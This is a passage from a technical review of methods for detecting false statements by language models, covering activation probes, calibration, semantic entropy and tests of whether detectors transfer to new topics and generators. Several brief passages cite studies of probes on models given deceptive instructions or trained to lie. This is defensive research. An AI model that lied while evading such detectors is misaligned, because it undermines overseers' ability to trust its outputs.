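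A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit 4,000 statements perfectly even if their labels are random, so its accuracy on the training data means very little. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) used a more careful method, training a probe for each layer on 5,000 statements with equal numbers of each label, validating on 1,000 more and testing on another 5,000. It held out pairs of topics so that the probe could not succeed by memorising words, and rescaled the inputs so that those with large values would not dominate.

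The layer and token a probe reads can matter more than the type of probe. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model it examined. For short answers, developers often probe the answer's tokens, such as the name or number, because the signal tends to be strongest there. Developers should choose the layer and token on validation data, since trying 32 layers on the test set and reporting the best result would exaggerate the probe's accuracy.

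### The first probe and later corrections

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, introduced this approach to detecting falsehoods. Their trained classifier was more reliable than the simpler method of using the probability that a model assigns to a sentence. That probability is related to truth, but it also depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are.

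*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes a classifier that used activations from five layers of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, recorded while the models processed true and false statements about six topics. The classifier had three hidden layers, with 256, 128 and 64 units, rather than a single set of weights. It was trained on five topics at a time and tested on the sixth.

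Later work found that the extra layers are largely unnecessary. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, linear probes did better than a multilayer one, and in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the two kinds performed almost equally well. Linear probes have fewer weights to fit and are easier to examine. Subtracting averages, as in the earlier example about cities and medicine, also gives usable weights.

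In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's method and another by Burns and colleagues, and found that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". They also argued that such methods would probably fail to measure a model's beliefs even if it had any. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) identified three flawed assumptions in earlier probing methods and proposed a probe that can sort statements into more than two categories.

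The word "lying" in Azaria and Mitchell's title can also mislead, because it implies that the model has the truth and conceals it. A model that invents a dissertation title may have no record of the real one, so its activations may not contain the correct answer.

### Truth, confidence or familiarity

A probe can predict errors well without measuring truth, because true answers also tend to be ones the model would endorse if asked and to concern subjects common in its training text. Testing the probe on ordinary examples does not show whether it detects truth, the model's endorsement, or how common the subject is.

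The case that probes detect truth rests partly on how widely some of them work. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that one set of weights could separate true from false statements across different kinds of fact. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction a probe uses to predict accuracy is almost at right angles to the direction behind a model's stated confidence, so such a probe does not simply measure stated confidence.

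But a model's stated confidence can differ from its private judgement of an answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested for that private judgement. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered each of a set of questions about mathematics and film actors eight times. For each question that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, Lu chose one correct and one incorrect answer and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. The useful cases were right answers that the model firmly rejected and wrong answers that it firmly endorsed.

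An invented example shows why these cases are informative. Each answer is represented by two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the second is 2 if the model endorses the answer and −2 if the model rejects it. The model endorses most right answers, at (1, 2), and rejects most wrong ones, at (−1, −2). Subtracting the second point from the first gives the probe's weights, (2, 4), and a high score means "right". A wrong answer that the model endorses, at (−1, 2), scores 6, and a right answer that it rejects, at (1, −2), scores −6. The probe gets both wrong, although it classifies all the ordinary cases correctly.

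Lu found this pattern in real models. Lu derived the weights from the difference between right and wrong answers in one subject and tested them on the other. The weights ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones between 57% and 87% of the time. Lu then separated the signal associated with correctness from the signal associated with the model's judgement. The judgement signal worked in both subjects for all four models, but the correctness signal scored below chance in all eight comparisons between subjects.

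Lu deliberately selected cases in which the models misjudged their own answers, so these results do not show that probes are usually wrong. The results also cover only simple averages of activations, not probes that a developer has tuned for one task. But wrong answers that the model endorses are a particularly important kind of plausible falsehood, because asking the model to check itself will not catch them either. The finding also agrees with Kumaran and colleagues' work on Gemma, in which the probe's output followed the model's verdict much more closely than it followed the truth.

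*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. The paper contrasts two kinds of error. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may generate a birthplace for her, such as Portland. A model may also generate the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often appear together in its training text. Recalling this real but misleading association resembles recalling a fact.

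The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual questions each. To classify the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the question and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change exceeded the average for right answers, they counted the error as associated with the subject. They then trained detectors to distinguish each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

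| What the detector used | Errors associated with the subject | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Errors associated with the subject made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers overall, but about 29% of its wrong answers about the most popular subjects. A probe can therefore score well on a test that mixes these errors with the other kind, yet miss many of the errors people encounter when they ask about famous people.

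Cheang and colleagues' method of classifying errors explains some of the similarity between associated errors and right answers, because it selected errors that depended heavily on the subject's name. They acknowledge this and show that other measurements, such as the strength of the model's representation of the subject, follow the same pattern. Their results also don't rule out some information about truth, since an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, whereas the subject's popularity didn't help at all.

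The confidence and familiarity explanations are compatible. A strong association with a familiar subject may lead a model both to produce a wrong answer and to endorse it. Both studies also show that a probe can do well overall and still fail on the most convincing errors.

A developer can improve the training data by including examples in which the truth differs from things that usually match it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that could not distinguish the truth from the answer a model's instructions prescribed, because the two always matched in the training examples. Adding labelled examples in which they differed let a probe recover the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 in one task. It is unclear how much this would help with facts that a model has never learned.

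Instructions can also make what a model appears to believe differ from what is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character.

### Calibrating the output and setting a threshold

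Both classifiers and probes produce a number between 0 and 1, but it may not be a reliable probability. A detector is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the statements to which it gives 0.8 are false. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the score by a constant T before converting it into a probability:

p = σ(z / T)

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's score z by a constant T before converting it to a probability. For a probe, z is w·h + b. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on validation data. Chundru and Biswas found a T of 1.69, so their classifier had been overconfident. The probability for a score of 3 fell from 0.95 to 0.86, and the probability for a score of −3 rose from 0.05 to 0.14. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the statements or which ones are above 0.5, so it doesn't affect accuracy at that threshold. It can change accuracy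 a lot at other thresholds.

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. If a statement has probability p of being false, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging costs less when

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

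Imagine a calibrated detector that gives 700 claims a probability of 0.02, 200 claims 0.15 and 100 claims 0.6. It should find that 14, 30 and 60 of them are false. With a cost of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, the results would be:

| Threshold | Claims flagged | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 44 | 436 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 210 | 14 | 336 |
| 0 (flag everything) | 1,000 | 896 | 0 | 896 |

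At the threshold of 0.1, 70% of the flags are false alarms, but the total cost is lower than at the other two thresholds. The formula assumes that a correct flag costs nothing. If someone has to check every flagged claim, correct flags also carry the cost of a check. Flagging a claim is then worthwhile when p exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of a miss, which here is 1/9, or about 0.11.

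The threshold works as intended only if the calibration data has the same base rate as the material in use. If a developer calibrates a detector on data that is half false, then uses it where 5% of statements are false, the odds implied by each reading must be divided by 19. A reading of 0.68 implies odds of about 2.1 to 1, which the correction reduces to 0.11 to 1, or a probability of 0.1. The developer should therefore flag readings above 0.68 instead of 0.1, which would produce far too many false alarms.

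Researchers who compare detectors often choose thresholds by other rules. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* used a threshold of 0.5 for its probes and the threshold that maximised H − F for the competing methods. Maximising H − F doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error is or how common falsehoods are, so it is useful for comparing detectors but may be a poor way to set the threshold for a legal or medical service.

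### Wrong details that fit their context

Some detectors save compute by using a *sentence encoder* instead of a large classifier. A sentence encoder is a smaller model that represents a whole text as a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers usually train encoders by contrastive learning, which moves the embeddings of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. A detector can then measure how close an answer's embedding is to that of the question or source.

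In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) argues that this training limits what such a detector can find. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are equally suitable kinds of answer to a question about the capital of Australia. An encoder places them close together because they share a topic and appear in similar sentences, even though only "Canberra" is correct.

The taxonomy divides false answers by their position among the embeddings:

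- An answer that ignores its source may stay closer to the question than to the source. The ratio of the two angles can reveal this.
- An answer with an invented institution or mechanism often moves away from the region where suitable answers lie. Marín compares the direction of this movement with the average direction for verified answers.
- An answer with a wrong detail in the right context stays in the same region as the right answer. Marín predicts that angles between embeddings cannot separate the two.

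To test encoders on realistic falsehoods, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, without looking anything up. The questions covered nine fields, including programming, finance and medicine. Each false answer had a verified counterpart of similar length, with averages of 57.3 and 55.6 words. Marín counted a pair as correctly judged if the encoder placed the true answer closer to the question than the false one. Guessing would succeed half the time. The ranges below cover four encoders:

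| Source of the false answers | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| A person answering from memory | 69–78% |
| Claude, told to write plausible false answers to the same questions | 73–76% |
| ChatGPT, in a sample of 500 HaluEval pairs | 88–97% |

Marín attributes the high scores on HaluEval to traces that models leave when told to write falsehoods. The middle row is evidence against this, because Claude followed a similar instruction and its answers were about as hard to detect as the person's. HaluEval's questions and very short correct answers are more likely explanations. Either way, the HaluEval scores greatly overstate how well these encoders judge longer, matched answers.

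The detection rate for the person's mistakes was 87.8% in fields where answers mostly explain how the world works, compared with 56.9% in fields where answers follow a standard form, such as programming. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the person described the repair of misfolded proteins, which brought in vocabulary from another part of biology. Another false answer described the database command GROUP BY as a way to split work between computers. It had the usual structure of a programming explanation, and only the function was wrong.

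An inference classifier judged 57.5% of the 212 pairs correctly from only the questions and answers. This result is weak evidence of how well a classifier would do if it could compare an answer with a source. A source that names Canberra as Australia's capital would give such a classifier direct evidence against "Sydney".

Marín used 817 pairs from TruthfulQA to test detection of wrong details in the right context. Comparing directions gave an AUROC of 0.535, close to chance. Plain similarity to the question gave 0.365, so false answers were usually closer to the question than true ones. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, an apparent exception to the prediction. Marín attributes this to style, and Namjoo and colleagues' surface features scored almost the same on TruthfulQA. Repeating the test on their pruned set would show how much of the signal remains without those cues.

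The evidence for a general limit is incomplete. Marín offers no formal proof, and all 212 false answers came from one English speaker. The prediction is also partly true by definition, because the taxonomy identifies these errors by their closeness to suitable answers. It is unclear how many of a generator's errors are of this kind. Even so, the Sydney example is a good reason not to rely on similarity alone for names, dates and numbers.

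### Detectors that need no labelled examples

*Semantic entropy* avoids labels by checking whether a generator keeps giving the same answer. The detector asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates

S = −Σ q_k ln q_k

where q_k is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers all give the same dissertation title, S is 0. If they give five titles twice each, S is ln 5, or about 1.61. A high value suggests that the generator is guessing.

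Marín cites an AUROC of 0.79 for this method and notes that it needs 5 to 20 answers per question, which multiplies the computation required. It also misses errors that a generator repeats. If all ten answers name Sydney as the capital of Australia, S is 0. Cheang and colleagues found that consistency-based methods, like probes, struggled with errors associated with a familiar subject.

A detector can also estimate uncertainty from a single answer. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest change in activations that would make the generator choose a different token, then averages this distance over the answer. On a set of common-sense questions, the best version of this method had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for a standard measure based on token probabilities. Neither is accurate enough for an important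 decision, but both add almost no computation.

The simplest alternative is to ask a model whether a statement is true. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), GPT-3.5 caught 21.9% of false statements when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step. The other published scores for step-by-step reasoning imply a false-alarm rate of about 11%. GPT-3.5 caught over 80% of false statements about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It did better on popular facts, as expected of a detector that relies on stored knowledge.

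Asking a model whether its own statement is true may work better when the model has the right answer but gives a wrong one. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that models classified their own statements, including lies that researchers had trained them to tell, as truthful or not with an average AUROC of 0.82. Anthropic's best method raised this to 0.88. Honest mistakes are harder to detect because the model may not have the right answer to compare them with.

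Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, compared several of these approaches on three datasets. They also introduced a probe that needs no human labels. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason about each statement and say how likely it was to be true, then trained a probe to predict that estimate from the activations at the end of its reasoning. The average accuracies were:

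| Method | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling ten responses (SAR) | 59.9% | 66.0% | 58.7% |
| Asking Llama 3.1 8B directly | 85.4% | 63.7% | 60.2% |
| Probe trained on Llama's own estimates | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Same probe trained on true labels | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe, trained on true labels | 89.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 91.0% | 75.6% | 69.6% |

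The third and fourth rows differ only in the labels, so comparing them shows the effect of correct labels. The gain was just 0.9 points on True-False, which consists mostly of short statements about familiar topics. It was 6.2 points on HaluEval2 and 9.4 on HELM, which contain longer text written by models. Llama's estimates were probably less accurate on those two datasets, and the probe trained on them learned Llama's errors.

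The comparison is less fair to sampling. Srey and colleagues set the sampling method's threshold at the median score in each dataset, so it labeled half the statements false regardless of how many were actually false. Using AUROC would have avoided this problem.

Without any training examples, GPT-4o did about as well on the first two datasets as the probes with true labels, and newer models might do better. But on HELM, GPT-4o was 8.2 points behind the best probe, which had a considerable advantage because it had trained on labelled text from the same generators that wrote the test items.

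## Testing whether detection transfers to new topics and generators

Unlike the best probe on HELM, a detector in everyday use will be used on generators, subjects and kinds of question that its training data did not include. *Transfer* means that detection still works on them. A detector can work after one of these changes and fail after another, so each needs its own test.

### Holding something out

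Developers often test a detector by shuffling a dataset, training on 80% of it and testing on the other 20%. Both parts have the same topics, generators and labelling method, so a shortcut that works on the training data also works on the test data. The earlier classifier, trained on true statements about cities and false ones about medicine, had mostly learned to distinguish the topics. It would score 100% on a random split of that data, but 0% on false statements about cities and true ones about medicine.

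A transfer test holds out a whole condition:

- To test a new topic, a developer might train on history and law and test on medicine, keeping the generator, the question format and the labelling method.
- To test a new dataset or format, the developer takes questions from another collection, or tests on paragraphs after training on one-line answers.
- To test a new generator, the developer has another model answer the same questions.

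Real datasets usually differ in several of these respects at once. If a score falls, the developer then cannot tell which change caused it.

The most informative design is a grid, in which the developer trains one detector on each condition and tests it on every condition. Here is an invented grid of AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on history | Tested on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.90 | 0.75 |
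| Medicine | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Reading across the top row, the history detector seems to lose 0.15 when it moves to medicine. But a detector trained on medicine scores only 0.76 there, so the medical items are simply harder. Training on the wrong topic cost just 0.01. Comparisons within a column are fairer because the test items stay the same. One way to express them is

share kept = (AUROC after training elsewhere − 0.5) / (AUROC after training on the same condition − 0.5)

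The history detector keeps 0.25/0.26, or 96%, of the above-chance performance available on medicine. The medicine detector keeps 0.34/0.40, or 85%, on history.

The developer also has to choose the threshold, the layer and any other settings without using data from the held-out condition, because using that data would adapt the detector to the condition.

### New generators

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports such a grid for five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The paper's probes estimate the probability that each token belongs to a false detail, such as an invented name, date or citation. A detail's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

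Training these probes required labels for individual details in long answers. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the details, search the web for each one, and mark it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two as false. A person checked 50 of the details and agreed with Claude's labels on 84%. The researchers also tested Claude on paraphrased Wikipedia passages into which they had inserted 904 errors. Claude caught 729 (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

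These labels could be biased in a way that no grid would reveal. If Claude cannot find evidence for an obscure but true detail, the detail counts as false, so a probe may learn to flag obscurity. Because Claude labelled the answers in every cell of the grid, flagging obscurity would raise the probe's score in all of them.

The five models answered the same 2,000 test prompts, so the grid isolates the effect of the generator well. A probe's AUROC on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's answers. A fall from 0.89 to 0.86, for instance, would leave 92% of the above-chance performance. For a probe on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, training on labelled answers from Llama 3.1 8B instead of Mistral's own changed the results by no more than 0.02. Other developers can therefore reuse the labelled answers, which were expensive to produce.

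To check another model's answer, a probe uses the activations that its own model produces while reading that answer. These activations can reflect only what the reading model knows or recognises and cues in the text, not whether the original generator was guessing. This fits the grid, where probes on larger models did better on every generator's answers and every probe did worse on answers from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state correct facts that a smaller one has never learned and so cannot tell from inventions. They also warn that the comparison between probes is not entirely fair, because each probe came with adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's weights, and a larger model has more of them.

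The second pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants to check a leading model with a small open one. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Outsiders cannot access the activations of most of these newer models, so they would have to run the text through a less knowledgeable model instead.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) report a less even result in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector looks for mistakes in reasoning, such as a wrong step in a calculation, and scores each token without using the generator's activations. They trained it on about 49,000 of GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems, labelled by four other models. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 labelled the mathematical test solutions. The table gives the F1 for finding wrong tokens in solutions that contain errors,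 on a scale from 0 to 100. The two figures for code come from different sets of programming problems.

| Test material | Trained on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 49.4 and 41.3 | 73.6 and 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, mathematics | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 22.4 and 27.6 | 68.2 and 56.8 |

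The detector held up on mathematics by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B but lost more than a third of its score on Gemini's. The right-hand column gives evidence against unfamiliar writing as the cause, since the score rose by only about one point with the mixture, which included Gemini's mathematics.

Gemini's errors may instead be rarer, which lowers F1 even if the detector is just as sensitive. Suppose a detector catches 60% of wrong tokens and flags 2% of correct ones. Its F1 is 61 if 5% of the tokens are wrong, but 34 if only 1% are. An AUROC for each generator would distinguish the two explanations, because it does not depend on how common the errors are.

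The gains on code are large, but the mixture also contained code by both generators, so the right-hand column measures how much a developer can gain by labelling examples of the new material, not how well detection transfers. But the share of tokens wrongly flagged in error-free programs by GPT-4o-mini also rose, from about 1% to 5% on one set of problems and from 1% to 6% on the other.

Min and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs less compute. They trained separate detectors for mathematics and code, then combined their weights. This raised the scores on code almost as much as mixed training did, but lowered the score on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics to between 41 and 50.

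### New topics and formats

Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on two datasets that they had left out of training. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with semantic entropy for comparison:

| Test | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers, used in training) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
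| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The training prompts included many about medicine, so HealthBench tested the probes on new questions but not on a new topic. The result shows that the probes can transfer from one set of medical questions to another, but not how a probe that had never trained on medicine would do.

MATH changed both the topic and the format. The solutions contain no names or dates to score, so the researchers gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token. A good result suggests that the probes learned something broader than how to spot invented names. But longer solutions have more tokens that could score high, and wrong answers tend to be longer. A baseline that used only the length of each solution would show how much of the result length explains. The advantage over sampling also disappeared on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where semantic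 entropy scored 0.852 on MATH and the linear probe 0.845.

Linear probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the other way round. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of specialised probes on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, however many short examples they received. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but a developer who needs to check long answers cannot rely on short ones alone. The short test was also fairly easy, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

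Even the best probe missed about 29% of false details on HealthBench at a false-alarm rate of 10%. When the researchers used a probe to stop a model from answering questions it was likely to get wrong, they lost about half of the correct answers in order to reduce errors by a worthwhile amount. The probes also target invented details, but many errors combine real details incorrectly. For example, the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in 2023 combines a real author, prize and year.

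*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector called CHECK on a second medical subject. One part of CHECK compares answers with a database, and the other is a classifier that needs no database. Five language models process each answer, and the classifier uses their token probabilities to measure how uncertain the models are and how much they disagree.

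The researchers trained this classifier on Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 15 standard questions about each of 100 clinical trials. The same Llama model judged whether the answers agreed with the database. On a random 20% of the answers, the classifier's AUROC was 0.95. The other 80% could include different answers about the same trials, so this score doesn't measure transfer.

It may also reflect a shortcut. The researchers chose training answers from two conditions. In one, Llama had received a full summary of the trial, and 97% of its answers were true and 0.3% false. In the other, it had received only the trial's title, and 38% were true and 31% false, with most of the rest impossible to settle from the database. About 99% of the false answers therefore came from the title-only condition, compared with about 28% of the true ones. A detector that could tell only which condition an answer came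 from would have a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.28. For a detector with a single yes-or-no reading,

AUROC = (1 + H − F) / 2

which gives about 0.85. Answers that Llama wrote with a summary in front of it probably contain more specific details, so the classifier may well have been able to tell them apart.

The second set concerned diseases and other disorders. GPT-4o wrote paragraphs from reference material, then rewrote them to be false. The classifier did even better on these paragraphs by AUROC, but its other results changed a great deal. (The d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.)

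| Measure | Clinical trials | Disorders |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, whole answers | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| False answers flagged (H) | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| True answers flagged (F) | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| d′ | 2.16 | 2.69 |
| c | +0.67 | −0.54 |
| AUROC, single claims | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The topic, the generator and the method of producing falsehoods all changed between the two sets, and the AUROC remained high. But the falsehoods were synthetic and not very subtle. GPT-4o was instructed to produce clear errors that a medical professional would recognise, and a paragraph can contain several of them. On single claims, which gave the classifier less information, its AUROC fell to 0.76. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of splitting specialised text into claims and labelling each one.

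The threshold did not transfer either. The classifier flagged few answers on clinical trials but many more on disorders, where its false positive rate was five times as high. If 5% of the answers were false, 46% of its flags would be correct on clinical trials and 20% on disorders. This change does not show up in AUROC. A developer who applies a detector to new material therefore needs some labelled examples of that material, if only to reset the threshold.

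CHECK also did well on medical exam questions and HealthBench, but the researchers trained new classifiers for these tests. The results therefore show that the method can be reused, not that a trained detector transfers. The HealthBench falsehoods were again GPT-4o's deliberate rewrites, and GPT-4o identified them with 96.2% accuracy when simply asked.

### Detectors that fell to chance

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska and colleagues at Samsung reach a much more negative conclusion about detectors that use activations. They began with RAGTruth, which combines three tasks based on supplied documents: answering questions, summarising news, and describing businesses from structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

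The researchers built a naive classifier that flags every business description and nothing else. It never examines whether a claim is true, but it nearly matched the specialised detectors on Llama 2 7B's responses:

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.712 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.704 |
| Probe that predicts semantic entropy | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, better of two versions | 0.746 |

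ReDeEP estimates how much a model relies on the supplied document and how much on its stored knowledge. The other version of ReDeEP scored 0.73 on the whole dataset. Within single tasks, where the shortcut doesn't help, it scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. The shortcut is also easy to learn from activations, since a linear probe could identify the business task with an AUROC of 1.0.

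They then tested whether detectors transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages from Wikipedia. On SQuAD, a linear probe scored 0.69 when trained on SQuAD and 0.51 when trained on RAGTruth, so by the earlier formula it kept about 7% of the above-chance performance. A random forest, which is a more complex classifier, fell from 0.66 to 0.50. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.55 on SQuAD when trained on RAGTruth. Training the linear probe on only the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which most resembles SQuAD, did not help (0.51). Linear probes trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth scored 0.45 with Llama 2 7B and 0.54 with Llama 3 8B.

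ReDeEP needs no training in the usual sense, but developers tune its settings. On the Dolly dataset, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

The researchers also ran a grid across RAGTruth's three tasks. For linear probes on Llama 2 7B, the AUROCs were:

| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on business descriptions | Tested on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
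| Questions | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Business descriptions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

These results are weaker evidence against transfer than they appear, because the probes barely worked even on the tasks they were trained on. The researchers used the layer that did best on the whole dataset, where a probe could score well just by recognising the task. A layer chosen separately for each training task might have contained a better signal. The SQuAD test is stronger evidence against transfer because probes trained on SQuAD clearly beat chance there, although it used the same choice of layer.

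Dubanowska and colleagues recommend starting with a precise definition of hallucination and then making five checks:

1. Compare the detector with naive classifiers based on features of the training set.
2. Compare it with simple linear probes.
3. Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another, even if it uses no labels.
4. Test whether it follows logic. For example, it should not accept both a statement and its negation.
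5. Test whether it can point to the incorrect part of an answer.

They also suggest narrower targets, such as whether a model knows a particular person or place. They acknowledge that some methods may transfer between particular pairs of datasets or work under stricter definitions.

### Why the results differ

Obeso and colleagues' probes still worked across changes of generator, dataset and topic, while the Samsung team's did no better than chance when transferred between two sets of questions about documents. The difference is partly due to how much changed in each test. When Obeso and colleagues varied the generator, the prompts and the labelling method stayed the same. Between the Samsung team's two datasets, RAGTruth and SQuAD, the questions, the length of the answers and the source of the labels all changed. Human annotators labelled RAGTruth, whereas Llama 3 70B labelled the SQuAD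 answers by comparing them with reference answers.

The labels also trained detectors for different tasks. RAGTruth's labels concern whether a supplied document supports the response, while Obeso and colleagues' concern whether a detail is true of the world. A model may recognise a famous name from memory, but to detect an unsupported claim it has to compare the claim with the document.

How precisely each team located errors probably mattered too. The Samsung team gave each response a single label and applied its linear probes only to the last token, though the error might be one date in the middle of a paragraph. Obeso and colleagues would label the date itself and train the probe on its tokens. They also trained their main probes on about 25,000 labelled answers, whereas RAGTruth has fewer than 3,000 prompts.

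A detector that scores poorly on new data may have learned a shortcut that works only on its training data. For example, a detector trained on RAGTruth could learn to recognise business descriptions, which would be useless on SQuAD because it contains none. A shortcut that exists in both the training and test sets makes transfer look better than it is, so a high score does not rule out a shortcut. Claude's possible bias against obscure facts could have this effect in Obeso and colleagues' grid.

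Training the more precise probes on one RAGTruth task and testing them on the others would help distinguish between these explanations. RAGTruth already marks which words are wrong, so this test would not need new labels.

### Is there one direction for truth?

A detector that uses activations could transfer widely if models represented truth the same way in every subject. A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and a statement's score depends on how far its activations lie along that direction. Marks and Tegmark's probes worked across different kinds of fact, which suggested that one direction might work for many of them.

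*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether shared wording could explain that success. It trains a second classifier on the same source data, using only the words and short phrases in each statement, and tests it on the same new data as the probe. The second classifier's score, called a *transfer floor*, shows how well a classifier can do on the new data from wording alone.

In one comparison, the training statements said that cities were or were not in particular countries, and the test statements denied that a Spanish word had a particular English meaning. The transfer floor was 0.50, no better than guessing, while probes on two sizes of Llama 2 were right 96% and 99% of the time. Wording therefore does not explain the transfer. Familiarity might still explain some of it, since these are simple facts that probably appeared many times in the models' training data. A transfer floor would be useful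 in any grid, because it tests for shortcuts that the training and test sets share.

The mix of positive and negative statements in the training data was important. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple positive statements alone. From the fourth layer onward, they separated true from false almost perfectly. But between the fourth and tenth layers, their AUROC on negated versions of the statements was close to 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement as more truthful than the true ones.

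This would happen if the probe had learned whether two names belong together:

| Statement | Do the names belong together? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, association and truth give the same answer, so those rows can't teach the probe to distinguish them. In the last two, association gives the wrong answer. In the middle layers, the same training produced probes that also worked well on negated statements. A developer who chose a layer using only positive statements could easily pick an early one, because its score would already be nearly perfect. Including negated statements in the training and validation data would expose the problem.

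Results on more distant tasks conflict. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on MMLU's exam questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. These probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on 70% of MMLU itself. This is encouraging for transfer, but a probe trained on different data should not normally beat one trained on the same kind of data. Exam questions may be poor training material, in which case the transferred probes' advantage is partly due to a weak baseline.

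*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes did not transfer reliably when the new task differed markedly from the training task. Probes trained on separate tasks had dissimilar weights, and probes restricted to a few features used mostly different ones. Combining several probes did not solve the problem. The paper concludes that models probably have several incompatible representations of truth.

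The failure to transfer is more direct evidence of this than the dissimilar weights, which help explain the failure but are not enough on their own. Suppose two numbers in the activations are both 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. A probe with weights (1, 0) and another with weights (0, 1) would both be right every time, on their own data and each other's, even though their weights are at right angles.

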